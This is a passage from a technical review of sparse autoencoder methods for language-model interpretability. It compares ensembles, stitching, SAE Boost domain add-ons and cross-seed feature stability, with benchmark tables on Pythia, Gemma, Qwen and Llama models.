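| Pythia-70M, surgeon/psychologist | 0.027 ± 0.006 | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
| Pythia-70M, attorney/teacher | 0.017 ± 0.003 | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |
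| Pythia-160M, professor/nurse | 0.626 ± 0.134 | 0.559 ± 0.102 | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.778 ± 0.038 |
| Pythia-160M, architect/journalist | 0.485 ± 0.125 | 0.703 ± 0.085 | 0.770 ± 0.002 | 0.802 ± 0.053 |
| Pythia-160M, surgeon/psychologist | 0.543 ± 0.262 | 0.729 ± 0.080 | 0.709 ± 0.006 | 0.746 ± 0.108 |
| Pythia-160M, attorney/teacher | 0.318 ± 0.105 | 0.358 ± 0.046 | 0.414 ± 0.002 | 0.341 ± 0.029 |
| Gemma 2-2B, professor/nurse | 0.406 ± 0.007 | 0.154 ± 0.127 | 0.415 ± 0.137 | 0.594 ± 0.037 |
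| Gemma 2-2B, architect/journalist | −0.391 ± 0.122 | −0.339 ± 0.177 | −0.259 ± 0.029 | −0.528 ± 0.160 |
| Gemma 2-2B, surgeon/psychologist | 0.206 ± 0.122 | 0.291 ± 0.106 | 0.121 ± 0.064 | 0.415 ± 0.177 |
| Gemma 2-2B, attorney/teacher | −0.126 ± 0.141 | −0.252 ± 0.269 | −0.099 ± 0.061 | 0.237 ± 0.076 |

Boosting has a higher mean than the base SAE in eleven of the twelve rows, and their intervals do not overlap in five. It has a higher mean than the expanded SAE in ten rows, but only three rows have non-overlapping intervals.

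On Pythia-70M, boosting has the best score in the table, 0.066, which leaves more than 93% of the gap in place. With the accuracies in the example above, that would be a gain of less than two percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues warn that small models may represent concepts such as professions only weakly, which could be part of the reason. On Gemma, every method made the architect/journalist classifier worse than it was before the deletion, and boosting worsened it the most.

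Chanin's audit gives another reason for caution. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations with known features and compared them with a perfect SAE built from the true features. When he deleted ten latents, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher on bias removal than the perfect one. With 50 or more deletions, SAEs that had recovered the true features better tended to score lower. He recommends avoiding both the bias removal test and targeted probe perturbation. Boosting's lead is therefore better read as a result on this deletion task than as evidence that its latents are closer to the model's own features.

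### Targeted probe perturbation

The next test also deletes latents, but it has no biased classifier. It starts from texts in several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and trains one probe per class. For each class $i$, the suite deletes the latents most important to that class's probe and measures how much accuracy every probe loses. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of probe $j$ before the deletion and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the deletion for class $i$, the score can be written as

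$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If deleting the accountant latents lowers the accuracy of the accountant probe by 0.10 and that of the other probes by 0.02 on average, the accountant class contributes 0.08 to the score. A high score means that a few latents capture each class and have little effect on the probes for other classes.

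| Model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.0164 ± 0.0015 | 0.0147 ± 0.0008 | 0.0075 ± 0.0004 | 0.0187 ± 0.0005 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.2635 ± 0.0149 | 0.2886 ± 0.0138 | 0.0163 ± 0.0012 | 0.2701 ± 0.0128 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.0958 ± 0.0162 | 0.1377 ± 0.0102 | 0.0162 ± 0.0008 | 0.1168 ± 0.0070 |

Naive bagging's score is 46% of the base SAE's on Pythia-70M, 17% on Gemma and 6% on Pythia-160M. Boosting scores slightly higher than the base SAE, and the expanded SAE scores highest on the two larger models.

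This test is very noisy. When Chanin deleted 20 latents from a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE and repeated the evaluation five times, the scores had a mean of 0.069 and a standard deviation of 0.021. By his formula, two five-run means would have to differ by about 0.03 to count as different. Boosting's gain of 0.021 on Gemma is smaller than that, but naive bagging's loss of 0.080 is larger.

### Why deleting latents from an averaged ensemble does so little

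Gadgil and colleagues attribute naive bagging's poor results on deletion tasks to redundancy. If more than 20 latents in the ensemble represent gender, deleting 20 leaves some in place. The effect is stronger than this explanation suggests because of the way the ensemble combines its members.

In both deletion tests, the suite adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after the deletion. The result is the original activation minus whatever the deleted latents contributed. In an averaged ensemble of $J$ members, each latent contributes only a $J$-th of what it would in its own SAE, so deleting a set $L$ of latents gives

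$$a' = a - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{(i,j)\in L} c_i^{(j)} f_i^{(j)}.$$

Suppose every SAE represents "accountant" with four latents, for audits, taxes, ledgers and certification, and each contributes 1 to the accountant probe. Deleting those four latents from a base SAE removes the full contribution of 4. An ensemble of eight such SAEs has 32 latents for the concept, each contributing 1/8. If the audit latents rank slightly above the others, the top four are all copies of the audit latent. Deleting them removes 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 and leaves 3.5. Removing the full contribution from the ensemble takes all 32 deletions.

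In general, deleting 20 latents from an ensemble of eight has the same effect as deleting 2.5 latents from each member and averaging the results. As a rough check, Chanin measured targeted probe perturbation scores on the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE of 0.009 with two deletions, 0.022 with five and 0.069 with 20. Interpolating between the first two gives about 0.011 for 2.5 deletions, or 16% of the score for 20. Naive bagging kept a similar share of the base SAE's score on Gemma, 17%. The close match is partly luck, given the noise, and it assumes that Gadgil and colleagues deleted 20 latents, as Karvonen and colleagues do in their main results.

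On Pythia-160M, boosting scores 17 times as high as naive bagging, even though both have the same number of latents and the same total L0 of 1,024. The number of active latents therefore can't explain the difference.

RAVEL, which doesn't fix the number of deletions, supports the same conclusion. It tests whether one attribute of a city can be changed without changing others, for example making the language model answer as if Paris were in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. A trained mask selects which latents to copy from the activation for "Tokyo" to the one for "Paris", and it can select all eight copies of a feature. On Gemma, naive bagging got the best score, 0.7625 ± 0.0010, compared with 0.7520 for boosting, 0.7468 for the expanded SAE and 0.7355 for the base SAE. Better reconstruction probably helped too, because RAVEL leaves out the step that adds the reconstruction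 error back. On the Pythia models the four methods differ by at most 0.005, but those scores are weak evidence because, as Chanin points out, the suite's RAVEL prompts were chosen for Gemma.

Bias removal on Pythia-160M fits this explanation less well. Naive bagging has a higher mean than the base SAE on all four pairs, by 0.07 to 0.29, but the intervals overlap on every pair except architect/journalist. Gender in a biography may depend on a few strong pronoun latents, so two or three deletions per member may be enough to remove it. The base SAE's additional deletions could then also remove information about the profession. Too many deletions can hurt, since Chanin's bias-removal score on the 16,000-latent SAE fell from 0.410 with 50 deletions to 0.302 with 500. But nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the Pythia-160M result.

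### Whether merging the copies would help

Merging duplicate latents should undo most of the loss for features that every member has learned. In the accountant example, merging the eight audit latents gives one latent that contributes 8 × 1/8 = 1, and the same holds for the other three concepts. Deleting four latents then removes the full contribution of 4 again. Merging would also help concept detection with five latents, because the top five would have to be five different features. The merged ensemble would then do about as well as the base SAE on these tasks, but this gives no reason to expect it to do better.

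Single SAEs have little need for deduplication. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counted duplicates in SAEs with 3,072 latents trained on GPT-2 and found 27 in a TopK SAE, 161 in a ReLU SAE and 517 in a matching-pursuit SAE. But in the naive-bagging ensemble on GELU-1L, about 60% of the features have a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature has a match in another run about 75% of the time on average. At that rate, a feature in an ensemble of eight SAEs would have a match in just over five of the other seven.

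Near-duplicate latents can distort deletion experiments even in ordinary SAEs. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) found a weak correlation (0.22) between a latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour and the measured effect of deleting it in a Gemma Scope SAE. It found no significant correlation in two SAEs with fewer near-duplicates. The paper recommends publishing the distribution of nearest-neighbour similarities, which would be especially informative for an ensemble.

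One limit of merging is that the copies it combines are not exact. If two features with a cosine of 0.7 become one feature halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.92. When only one of the originals should fire, the merged feature misses about 15% of that original's squared length. A stricter cosine threshold reduces this error but leaves more copies unmerged.

Features can also split differently across runs. One SAE may have a single latent for female pronouns where another has separate latents for "she" and "her", and no pairwise merge can match them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) raises this problem for a test on image models. In the test, the researchers delete a feature in one SAE and its match in another, then compare the changes in the model's output. A match passes if the squared difference between the two changes is at most a quarter of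 the squared size of the first. This would be a good check before merging two latents, because it compares their effects on the output rather than only their directions.

Merging can't help with a feature that only one of the eight members has learned. Deleting that feature from the ensemble removes an eighth of what deleting it from its own SAE would remove, because the other seven members represent the same content through different latents.

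Deleting the top 20 latents in each member separately, 160 in all, would avoid all three problems. Since the probes are linear, a probe's output after this deletion is the average of its outputs after the eight separate deletions. The ensemble would then work like eight base SAEs voting, which is closer to what bagging does in supervised learning. However, anyone checking the deleted latents would have up to 160 to read instead of 20.

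### Interpretability scores and the total L0

The remaining test measures how well a written description captures each latent. The suite samples 1,000 latents that are not dead and has a language model describe each one from passages where it fires. In a separate call, a language model receives the description and 14 new passages, ten random and four chosen because the latent fires there, and predicts which ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of these predictions.

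| Model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.690 ± 0.128 | 0.714 ± 0.051 | 0.738 ± 0.147 | 0.863 ± 0.005 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.840 ± 0.003 | 0.852 ± 0.006 | 0.857 ± 0.004 | 0.852 ± 0.018 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.805 ± 0.002 | 0.799 ± 0.008 | 0.814 ± 0.002 |

If a latent fires in none of the ten random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 10 times out of 14, or 71% of the time. In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights scored 0.694, compared with 0.790 for the trained SAE it was modeled on. The base SAE and naive bagging on GELU-1L therefore score close to an uninformative dictionary.

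Boosting does much better on GELU-1L, probably because seven-eighths of its latents come from later SAEs, which are sparser. The average latent in the first SAE fires on about 2.3% of tokens, so it would be active somewhere in most 128-token passages. The average latent in the later SAEs fires on about 0.4% of tokens, which makes it much easier for the judge to distinguish passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't.

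Gadgil and colleagues conclude from these scores that the total L0 of an ensemble doesn't reliably indicate its interpretability. The scores can't test that, because the judge evaluates one latent at a time. Averaging scales a latent's coefficients by a constant and doesn't change which passages it fires on, so naive bagging should have the same expected score as the base SAE however many members it has. With 100 members, the Pythia-160M ensemble would activate 12,800 latents per token and still score about 0.84. The difference of 0.017 between the two methods on that model is probably noise that the intervals don't capture.

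The L0 during training affects what an SAE learns. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix correlated features when L0 is too low and learn degenerate mixtures when it is too high. Each member of an ensemble trains at its own L0, and concatenating the dictionaries afterwards can't mix their features, so each member's L0 is what matters for the quality of single latents. Karvonen and colleagues consider 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise across their tests. The Pythia-160M SAEs are within that range at 128, but the first SAEs on GELU-1L and Gemma are far above it, at about 380 and 950.

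A denser code also helps on some tests, which complicates comparisons with the base SAE. One such test measures feature absorption, where a general latent such as "starts with S" does not activate on some tokens because a more specific latent activates instead. On Gemma, the absorption rate was 0.0060 for the base SAE, 0.0039 for naive bagging, 0.0023 for the expanded SAE and 0.0020 for boosting. The expanded SAE and boosting have about the same L0 and their intervals overlap, so the improvement may come from density rather than boosting.

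Testing the claim about total L0 would require scoring whole codes. One could give a person or a language model the descriptions of all the latents active on a token, then measure how well that reader predicts the studied model's next word, or how long the reader takes to find the latent responsible for an error. With naive bagging on Gemma, the reader would get about 7,600 descriptions per token, most of them probably near-repeats.

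## Adding new latents to an existing dictionary

Averaging and boosting combine whole SAEs, so an ensemble contains every latent of every member, including near-copies. Someone who already has a good dictionary may want only the latents it lacks. These can come from a larger SAE or from a small one trained on the existing SAE's reconstruction errors.

### Novel latents and finer versions of old ones

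SAE stitching copies latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Bussmann and Leask (2024) introduced it in a blog post, *Stitching SAEs of Different Sizes*. They developed it with colleagues in a workshop paper, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024), and in the 2025 paper on canonical units. Most experiments use eight ReLU SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2.

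An SAE's output is a sum with one term per latent, so a latent from another SAE can be added by adding its term. The latent keeps its own encoder and fires on the same tokens as before. Leask and Bussmann added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE, one at a time, to the 768-latent SAE and measured the change in squared error. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE nearly always lowered the error, while those with a close match tended to raise it.

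This gave them a quick way to sort the larger SAE's latents. A latent is novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, which is either the same as a feature in the smaller SAE or a finer version of one. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 are novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE. The smaller SAE's error is 3.29 on inputs where this latent fires and 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error also rises on those inputs, but only by half as much.

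Adding all 657 novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, from 2.72 to roughly 2.45. The larger SAE's error is 2.22, so the novel latents account for about half of the difference. The other half must come from finer versions of features the smaller SAE already had.

### Why a second copy raises the error

Stitching adds latents at full strength, so it can overshoot when both SAEs have the same feature. Suppose an activation contains a feature with a coefficient of 4. The smaller SAE codes it as 3.8, for a squared error of 0.04, and the larger SAE codes it as 3.9. With both latents in one dictionary, the output contains 7.7 of the feature and the squared error is 13.69, close to the error of 16 from leaving the feature out. Naive bagging avoids this overshoot by dividing the coefficients, and boosting avoids it by training each SAE on the residual.

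More generally, let $r$ be the smaller SAE's residual and let the new latent have direction $f$ (of length 1) and coefficient $c$. The new squared error is

$$\|r - cf\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - 2c\,(f\cdot r) + c^2,$$

which is lower than before only if $f \cdot r > c/2$. The residual must still contain more than half of what the latent adds.

In a simple case, this condition gives the 0.7 threshold. Suppose the activation is $s$ times $f$, and the smaller SAE has one relevant feature, at an angle $\theta$ to $f$. Its best reconstruction is the projection of the activation onto that feature, which leaves a squared error of $s^2\sin^2\theta$. Adding $sf$ to this reconstruction leaves the projection as the new error, with a squared length of $s^2\cos^2\theta$. The addition therefore helps only when $\theta$ is more than 45 degrees, which means a cosine below 0.707. Leask and Bussmann chose 0.7 by looking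 at the measured changes in error, and the blog post describes the choice as somewhat arbitrary, although it notes that 0.7 is close to $1/\sqrt 2$.

Real latents can overlap with several others at once. If $f$ has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two perpendicular features in the smaller SAE, those two together cover 72% of its squared length. Adding $f$ would then raise the error even though its cosine with its nearest neighbour is below the threshold. This may partly explain why Leask and Bussmann needed a lower threshold, 0.4, for two Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

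A novel latent needn't represent new information. Leask and Bussmann trained another SAE on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent SAE and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into directions for science, famous people and Germany, among others. A smaller SAE with those features could describe much of what the Einstein latent adds, though less compactly.

### Swapping whole groups

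A latent for a finer version of an existing feature has to replace the existing latent, and the swap usually involves several latents at once. For example, the 768-latent SAE has one latent for days of the week, while the 49,152-latent SAE has separate latents for individual days. Replacing the days-of-the-week latent with only the Monday latent would lose the other six days.

Leask and Bussmann link a latent in one SAE to a latent in the other whenever their cosine similarity is above the threshold. Each set of latents connected by links forms a group, and a swap replaces the group's members from the smaller SAE with those from the larger one. Groups can be large when the larger SAE combines features. Suppose the smaller SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes, and the larger has nine, one per combination. The "blue square" latent links to both "blue" and "square", and every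 other combination links to its own colour and shape, so all 15 latents belong to one group.

Swaps nearly always reduce the number of active latents, because a blue square now takes one latent instead of two. They also lower the error on average in the paper's main experiment, which adds all the novel latents before swapping any groups. But an appendix reports that swapping groups into a smaller SAE generally raises the error. The order may explain the difference, because novel latents can still have cosine similarities of up to 0.7 with the old ones. Inserting them all therefore causes some overshoot, which later swaps could remove.

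### Stitching several SAEs together

In the blog post, Bussmann and Leask also build what they call Frankenstein SAEs, which collect novel latents from a series of SAEs of increasing size. One with about 40,000 latents reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, the whole series had 97,536 latents, so they had to train almost as many as for the ordinary SAE. They also had to retrain the decoder, because otherwise the partial overlaps between novel latents added up and made performance worse.

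These stitched SAEs are much denser than ordinary ones. The Frankenstein SAE, with 10,485 latents, has an L0 of 109.7, compared with 44.1 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask acknowledge that a weaker sparsity penalty would also lower the error and raise L0, and say in the comments that they don't necessarily see stitching as a good way to improve this trade-off. They argue, as Gadgil and colleagues do for ensembles, that L0 is only a proxy for interpretability and that the stitched latents fire on the same tokens as they did in the sparse SAEs they came from.

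The 2025 paper partly answers a commenter's question on the post about SAEs of the same size but different seeds. Between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so only about 6% would count as novel, compared with 43% when going from 768 latents to 1,536. For these SAEs, stitching in latents from a second run of the same size would add little. Paulo and Belrose found a much lower overlap of 42%, but their SAEs were TopK rather than ReLU, and their test required the encoder to match as well.

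In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found that, on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had a match in every one of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,000 latents. In some cases a broad feature weakened as the SAE grew, then came back at still larger sizes alongside its finer versions. If this also holds for language models' internal activations, a swap that replaces the weekday latent with latents for the seven days would discard a feature that a large enough SAE would keep.

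### SAE Boost: a small add-on for one subject

Stitching requires a larger SAE that already has the missing features. For specialised subjects, training one can take a lot of compute, because SAEs trained on general text mostly learn the features that are frequent in that text. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAE Boost, which instead trains a small second SAE on the errors that a general SAE makes on text from one domain.

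The general SAE stays frozen. For each activation $a$ from the domain text, it produces a reconstruction $\hat a$ and leaves an error $e = a - \hat a$. The add-on tries to reconstruct that error:

$$\hat e = W_{dec}^{res}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{enc}^{res}\,a + b_{enc}^{res}\right), \qquad \text{loss} = \|e - \hat e\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{reg},$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ the sparsity penalty. When both are in use, the final reconstruction is $\hat a + \hat e$. The add-on has 1,024 latents, of which an average of five fire per token, and trains on one billion tokens of the domain. Its decoder has no bias, so when none of its latents fire it adds exactly nothing and leaves the general SAE's output unchanged.

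The add-on's target is the error, but its encoder reads the original activation $a$. Unlike the later stages of a boosted ensemble, it therefore doesn't have to wait for the first SAE's output. After training, Koriagin and colleagues replace the limit on active latents with a fixed threshold for each latent, so whether a latent fires depends only on $a$ and that latent's own weights. The combined output is then

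$$\hat a + \hat e = \sum_{i} c_i(a)\, f_i + \sum_{j} c^{res}_j(a)\, f^{res}_j + b_{dec},$$

which is one ordinary SAE with 1,024 extra latents. Software written for single SAEs can use it as it is, and checking one add-on latent takes a single dot product.

Missing features are harder to detect when the encoder reads $a$ instead of the residual. Suppose the general SAE reconstructs the feature (1, 0) perfectly and lacks the feature (0.6, 0.8). On the activation (5, 0), where the missing feature is absent, an encoder direction equal to (0.6, 0.8) gives a false activation of 5 × 0.6 = 3. An encoder that reads the residual gets (0, 0) and outputs 0. The add-on can learn the encoder direction (0, 1.25) instead, which gives 0 on the known feature and 1 on the missing one. With thousands of overlapping features, though, no direction can give 0 on all the known ones. Koriagin and colleagues don't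 report results for an encoder that reads the residual, so it is unknown how much running the two SAEs in parallel hurts performance.

### Gains on specialised text

Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on layer 24 of two language models. For Qwen-2.5-7B they trained a general SAE on educational web text, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used a public SAE from the Llama Scope collection. The loss column shows how badly the language model predicts the next word when the reconstruction replaces its activations, so lower is better. The last column is calculated from the published explained variance.

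| Domain | Language model | Explained variance, general SAE | With add-on | Loss, general SAE | With add-on | Cut in unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.935 | 0.767 | 34% |
| Chemistry | Llama | 0.551 | 0.702 | 1.208 | 0.995 | 34% |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 4.716 | 2.060 | 50% |
| Russian | Llama | 0.657 | 0.713 | 2.538 | 2.411 | 16% |
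| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 2.464 | 2.279 | 26% |
| UN debates | Llama | 0.668 | 0.756 | 2.350 | 2.240 | 27% |

These cuts are about as large as those from an average later stage of the boosted ensembles, where each stage added around 16,000 new latents. The comparison favors SAE Boost, because the general SAE was trained on little text of this kind and had more room to improve. Gains were larger where the general SAE started out worse. On Japanese, explained variance doubled from 0.348 to 0.695. The tables omit the loss of the unmodified language models, so they don't show how much of the increase in loss caused by reconstruction remains.

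With enough training, the add-ons changed explained variance and loss on general text by less than 1%. Add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance there by up to 31%, presumably because their latents still fired on unrelated text. Koriagin and colleagues therefore warn against stopping training as soon as the domain scores look good. This requirement could be a serious obstacle for narrow subjects, where only a few million tokens may exist.

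### Other ways to adapt the dictionary

The paper compares SAE Boost with three alternatives, each also trained on one billion tokens of the domain. The table gives explained variance on Qwen, with L0 in brackets. The last column gives the range of explained variance on general text after adapting to each of the three domains.

| Method | UN debates | Chemistry | Russian | General text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
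| General SAE, unchanged | 0.693 (56) | 0.571 (47) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 |
| SAE Boost | 0.774 (61) | 0.716 (52) | 0.725 (62) | 0.719 |
| Ordinary new latents | 0.774 (64) | 0.726 (56) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708–0.716 |
| Most-changed latents put back | 0.703 (57) | 0.590 (49) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702–0.719 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 (50) | 0.837 (50) | 0.829 (50) | 0.448–0.517 |

Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights of the general SAE on the domain text. It gives by far the best reconstruction on that text, at a similar or lower L0, but makes the SAE much worse on other text. After fine-tuning on UN debates, explained variance on general text fell from 0.719 to 0.515 and L0 rose from 50 to 81. That may not matter to someone who will only study UN debates, but any labels already written for the old latents may no longer be accurate.

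"Ordinary new latents" means adding 1,024 latents to the general SAE and training only those. It ties with SAE Boost on UN debates and does slightly better on the other two domains, with more active latents each time. The similarity isn't surprising. If the old latents keep their coefficients and the new ones contribute $n$, the reconstruction error is

$$\|a - (\hat a + n)\|^2 = \|e - n\|^2,$$

which is the quantity that SAE Boost minimises. The difference lies mainly in how latents share the limit on how many may fire. New latents in one dictionary can compete with the old ones for places, whereas the add-on has five of its own.

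The extra active latents make the comparison harder to interpret. When Koriagin and colleagues increased the number of active latents in the UN debates add-on from five to ten, explained variance rose from 0.774 to 0.781 and L0 from 61 to 66. Interpolating to an L0 of 64 gives an explained variance of about 0.778, which is 0.004 higher than with ordinary new latents. If explained variance rose with L0 at the same rate for chemistry and Russian, ordinary new latents would lead there by about 0.004. SAE Boost still has the advantage of not affecting general text, where ordinary new latents lower explained variance by 0.003 to 0.011.

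The fourth row is labelled "SAE Stitching", but the procedure differs from Leask and Bussmann's. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tune the whole general SAE on the domain, pick the 1,024 latents whose directions changed the most, and put those back into the original SAE. They don't train a larger SAE or check that each latent differs from everything already in the dictionary. A latent that moved only a little during fine-tuning is close to its original, and Leask and Bussmann would swap such a latent rather than add it. The poor scores in this row are therefore not evidence against Leask and Bussmann's method. A fair test would train a larger SAE on data that includes the domain text and insert only its novel latents.

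### Three add-ons at once

Because each add-on trains against the same frozen SAE, a user can attach several and sum their outputs. Koriagin and colleagues combined the chemistry, Russian and UN-debate add-ons on Qwen. Explained variance on each domain fell slightly compared with using the matching add-on alone, from 0.716 to 0.711 on chemistry, 0.725 to 0.714 on Russian and 0.774 to 0.770 on UN debates. L0 rose by one to four. Explained variance on general text ranged from 0.712 to 0.715 across three tables that seem to describe the same combined SAE, which suggests that differences of 0.003 are within the noise.

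A small loss is expected because each add-on is trained independently of the others. If two of them learn the same missing feature, both will fire on it and the output will overshoot, as with a duplicate in stitching. Training them in sequence would prevent this, but the second add-on would then depend on the first, and neither could be removed or replaced on its own.

Chemistry, Russian and UN debates have little in common, so combining their add-ons was an easy test. Koriagin and colleagues also trained add-ons for six more languages, and in a two-dimensional map of the features, Portuguese lies next to Italian and German next to Dutch. Related languages probably share more missing features, so combining their add-ons would show whether the overshoot becomes a problem, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

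### Whether the new latents are useful

Explained variance is a poor measure of individual latents. Koriagin and colleagues also scored automatically written explanations of the latents. The scores averaged 0.75 for the 1,024 chemistry latents and 0.67 for 1,024 latents from the general SAE. They scored the chemistry latents on chemistry text and the general latents on general text, so some of the gap may come from the text.

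An earlier blog post, *Domain Specific SAEs*, tried much the same idea on Gemma 2B. It compared a small SAE trained on a general SAE's errors with a small SAE trained directly on the same textbooks (one to ten million tokens per subject). Two people, who didn't know which SAE each latent came from, rated how specific the latents were to the subject, and the SAE trained on errors scored higher in both mathematics and biology. Its latents were also rarer in ordinary web text and less similar to those of the general SAE. The SAE trained directly on the textbooks and a fine-tuned copy of the general SAE both preserved the language model's predictions slightly better. But fine-tuning hardly changed the encoder, so it improved reconstruction without changing the latents' interpretations.

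New features may still not beat simpler tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted SAEs for Gemma 2 9B to chat data and used them to detect harmful requests. Adapting the SAEs made the best single latent noticeably better at the task, but still worse than a linear classifier trained directly on the activations. A classifier using several latents was nearly perfect on familiar data but carried over less well to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Fine-tuning the SAEs and training them with chat data from the start gave similar results. The team didn't test add-ons, so SAE Boost might do better, but that would need to be shown.

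### The missing seed test

Koriagin and colleagues report no repeated runs, so we don't know how many of the 1,024 latents would appear again if they trained the same add-on from a different seed. The gains in explained variance are large enough that a new seed is unlikely to erase them, but it could erase the differences of 0.004 between SAE Boost and ordinary new latents. Claims about single latents are also less certain. For example, the paper lists a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts, whose nearest neighbours in the general SAE respond to numerical thresholds, names of people and phrases about risk. It may be a feature that the general SAE missed, or one of several ways to divide up the error on chemistry text.

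Results from other SAEs give some reason to expect an add-on's latents to recur across seeds, but they may not carry over. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds shrank as SAEs got more latents, and the add-on has only 1,024. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that fail to recur fire less often, and an average add-on latent fires about five million times during training. But these results come from SAEs trained on whole activations, while an add-on trains on an error that depends on the particular general SAE, including that SAE's own mistakes. There must be many such mistakes on Russian text, where the Qwen SAE explained less than half of the variance.

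Two tests would separate these influences. The first is to train several add-ons from different seeds on the same frozen SAE and estimate how likely each latent is to reappear. This would take little extra compute, since all the add-ons could share one pass of the language model and the general SAE over the data. If many latents failed to recur, one could pool the runs and keep only the latents that did. The second test is to repeat the training on a general SAE with a different seed. A chemistry feature present in the language model should appear in both add-ons, unless one of the general SAEs already has it, while a correction to one SAE's mistakes should appear only in the add-on trained on that SAE.

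## Building one dictionary from the features that recur across runs

Researchers can use extra runs to filter features as well as to find new latents. They train many SAEs, keep the features that most of them learned, and build a single SAE of ordinary size from those. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 as part of a larger study of which features recur and why the others don't.

### Estimating how often a feature reappears

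The experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. Every run used the same activations in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights.

To measure how reproducible a feature is, they pick one SAE as the anchor and look for each of its features in the other $N = 95$ SAEs. A feature $f_i$ reappears in SAE $k$ if some feature $f_j^{(k)}$ there has a cosine similarity with it of at least 0.7. The share of SAEs in which this happens estimates the feature's reappearance probability:

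$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left\{\max_j\; f_i\cdot f_j^{(k)} \ge 0.7\right\}$$

A feature with a match in 38 of the 95 SAEs gets an estimate of 0.40. The runs are independent, so the count follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/95}$, or about 0.05. With only four other SAEs, the standard error would be about 0.24.

Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if the estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). By these cut-offs, 52.2% of the features are stable and 9.8% are unstable. The average estimate is about 0.75. A second table in the paper gives 44.7% and 8.0% for the same layer and dictionary size, with no explanation for the difference, so these percentages are probably accurate only to within several points.

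The share of unstable latents varies with the setting. Among SAEs with 16,384 latents, it ranges from 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma 2-2B to 21.9% at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rises from 6.2% to 46.8% when the dictionary grows to 65,536 latents. Longer training lowers the share only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 setting, it levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Very few features were stable, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. Checking whether features recur across runs therefore detects a problem that explanation scores can miss.

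### What stable and unstable features do

The average unstable feature fires on 0.18% of tokens and the average stable one on 0.44%. Multiplying these rates by the number of features in each group gives about three unstable and 38 stable features among the 64 that fire on a token, so the unstable group is already a small part of the code.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features by masking randomly chosen ones (setting their coefficients to zero) and measuring the loss in explained variance. Because unstable features fire less often, the researchers masked four of them for every stable one. Four unstable features together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, yet masking the unstable features lowered explained variance only slightly, while masking the stable ones lowered it much more. When the researchers put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2,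 its next-word predictions also worsened only slightly with unstable features masked and much more with stable ones masked.

Stable and unstable features also have different explanations. Among features with good explanation scores, 38.9% of the unstable ones had an explanation containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in the explanations of 4.1% of the unstable features and 32.0% of the stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Tor", while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified 100 features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

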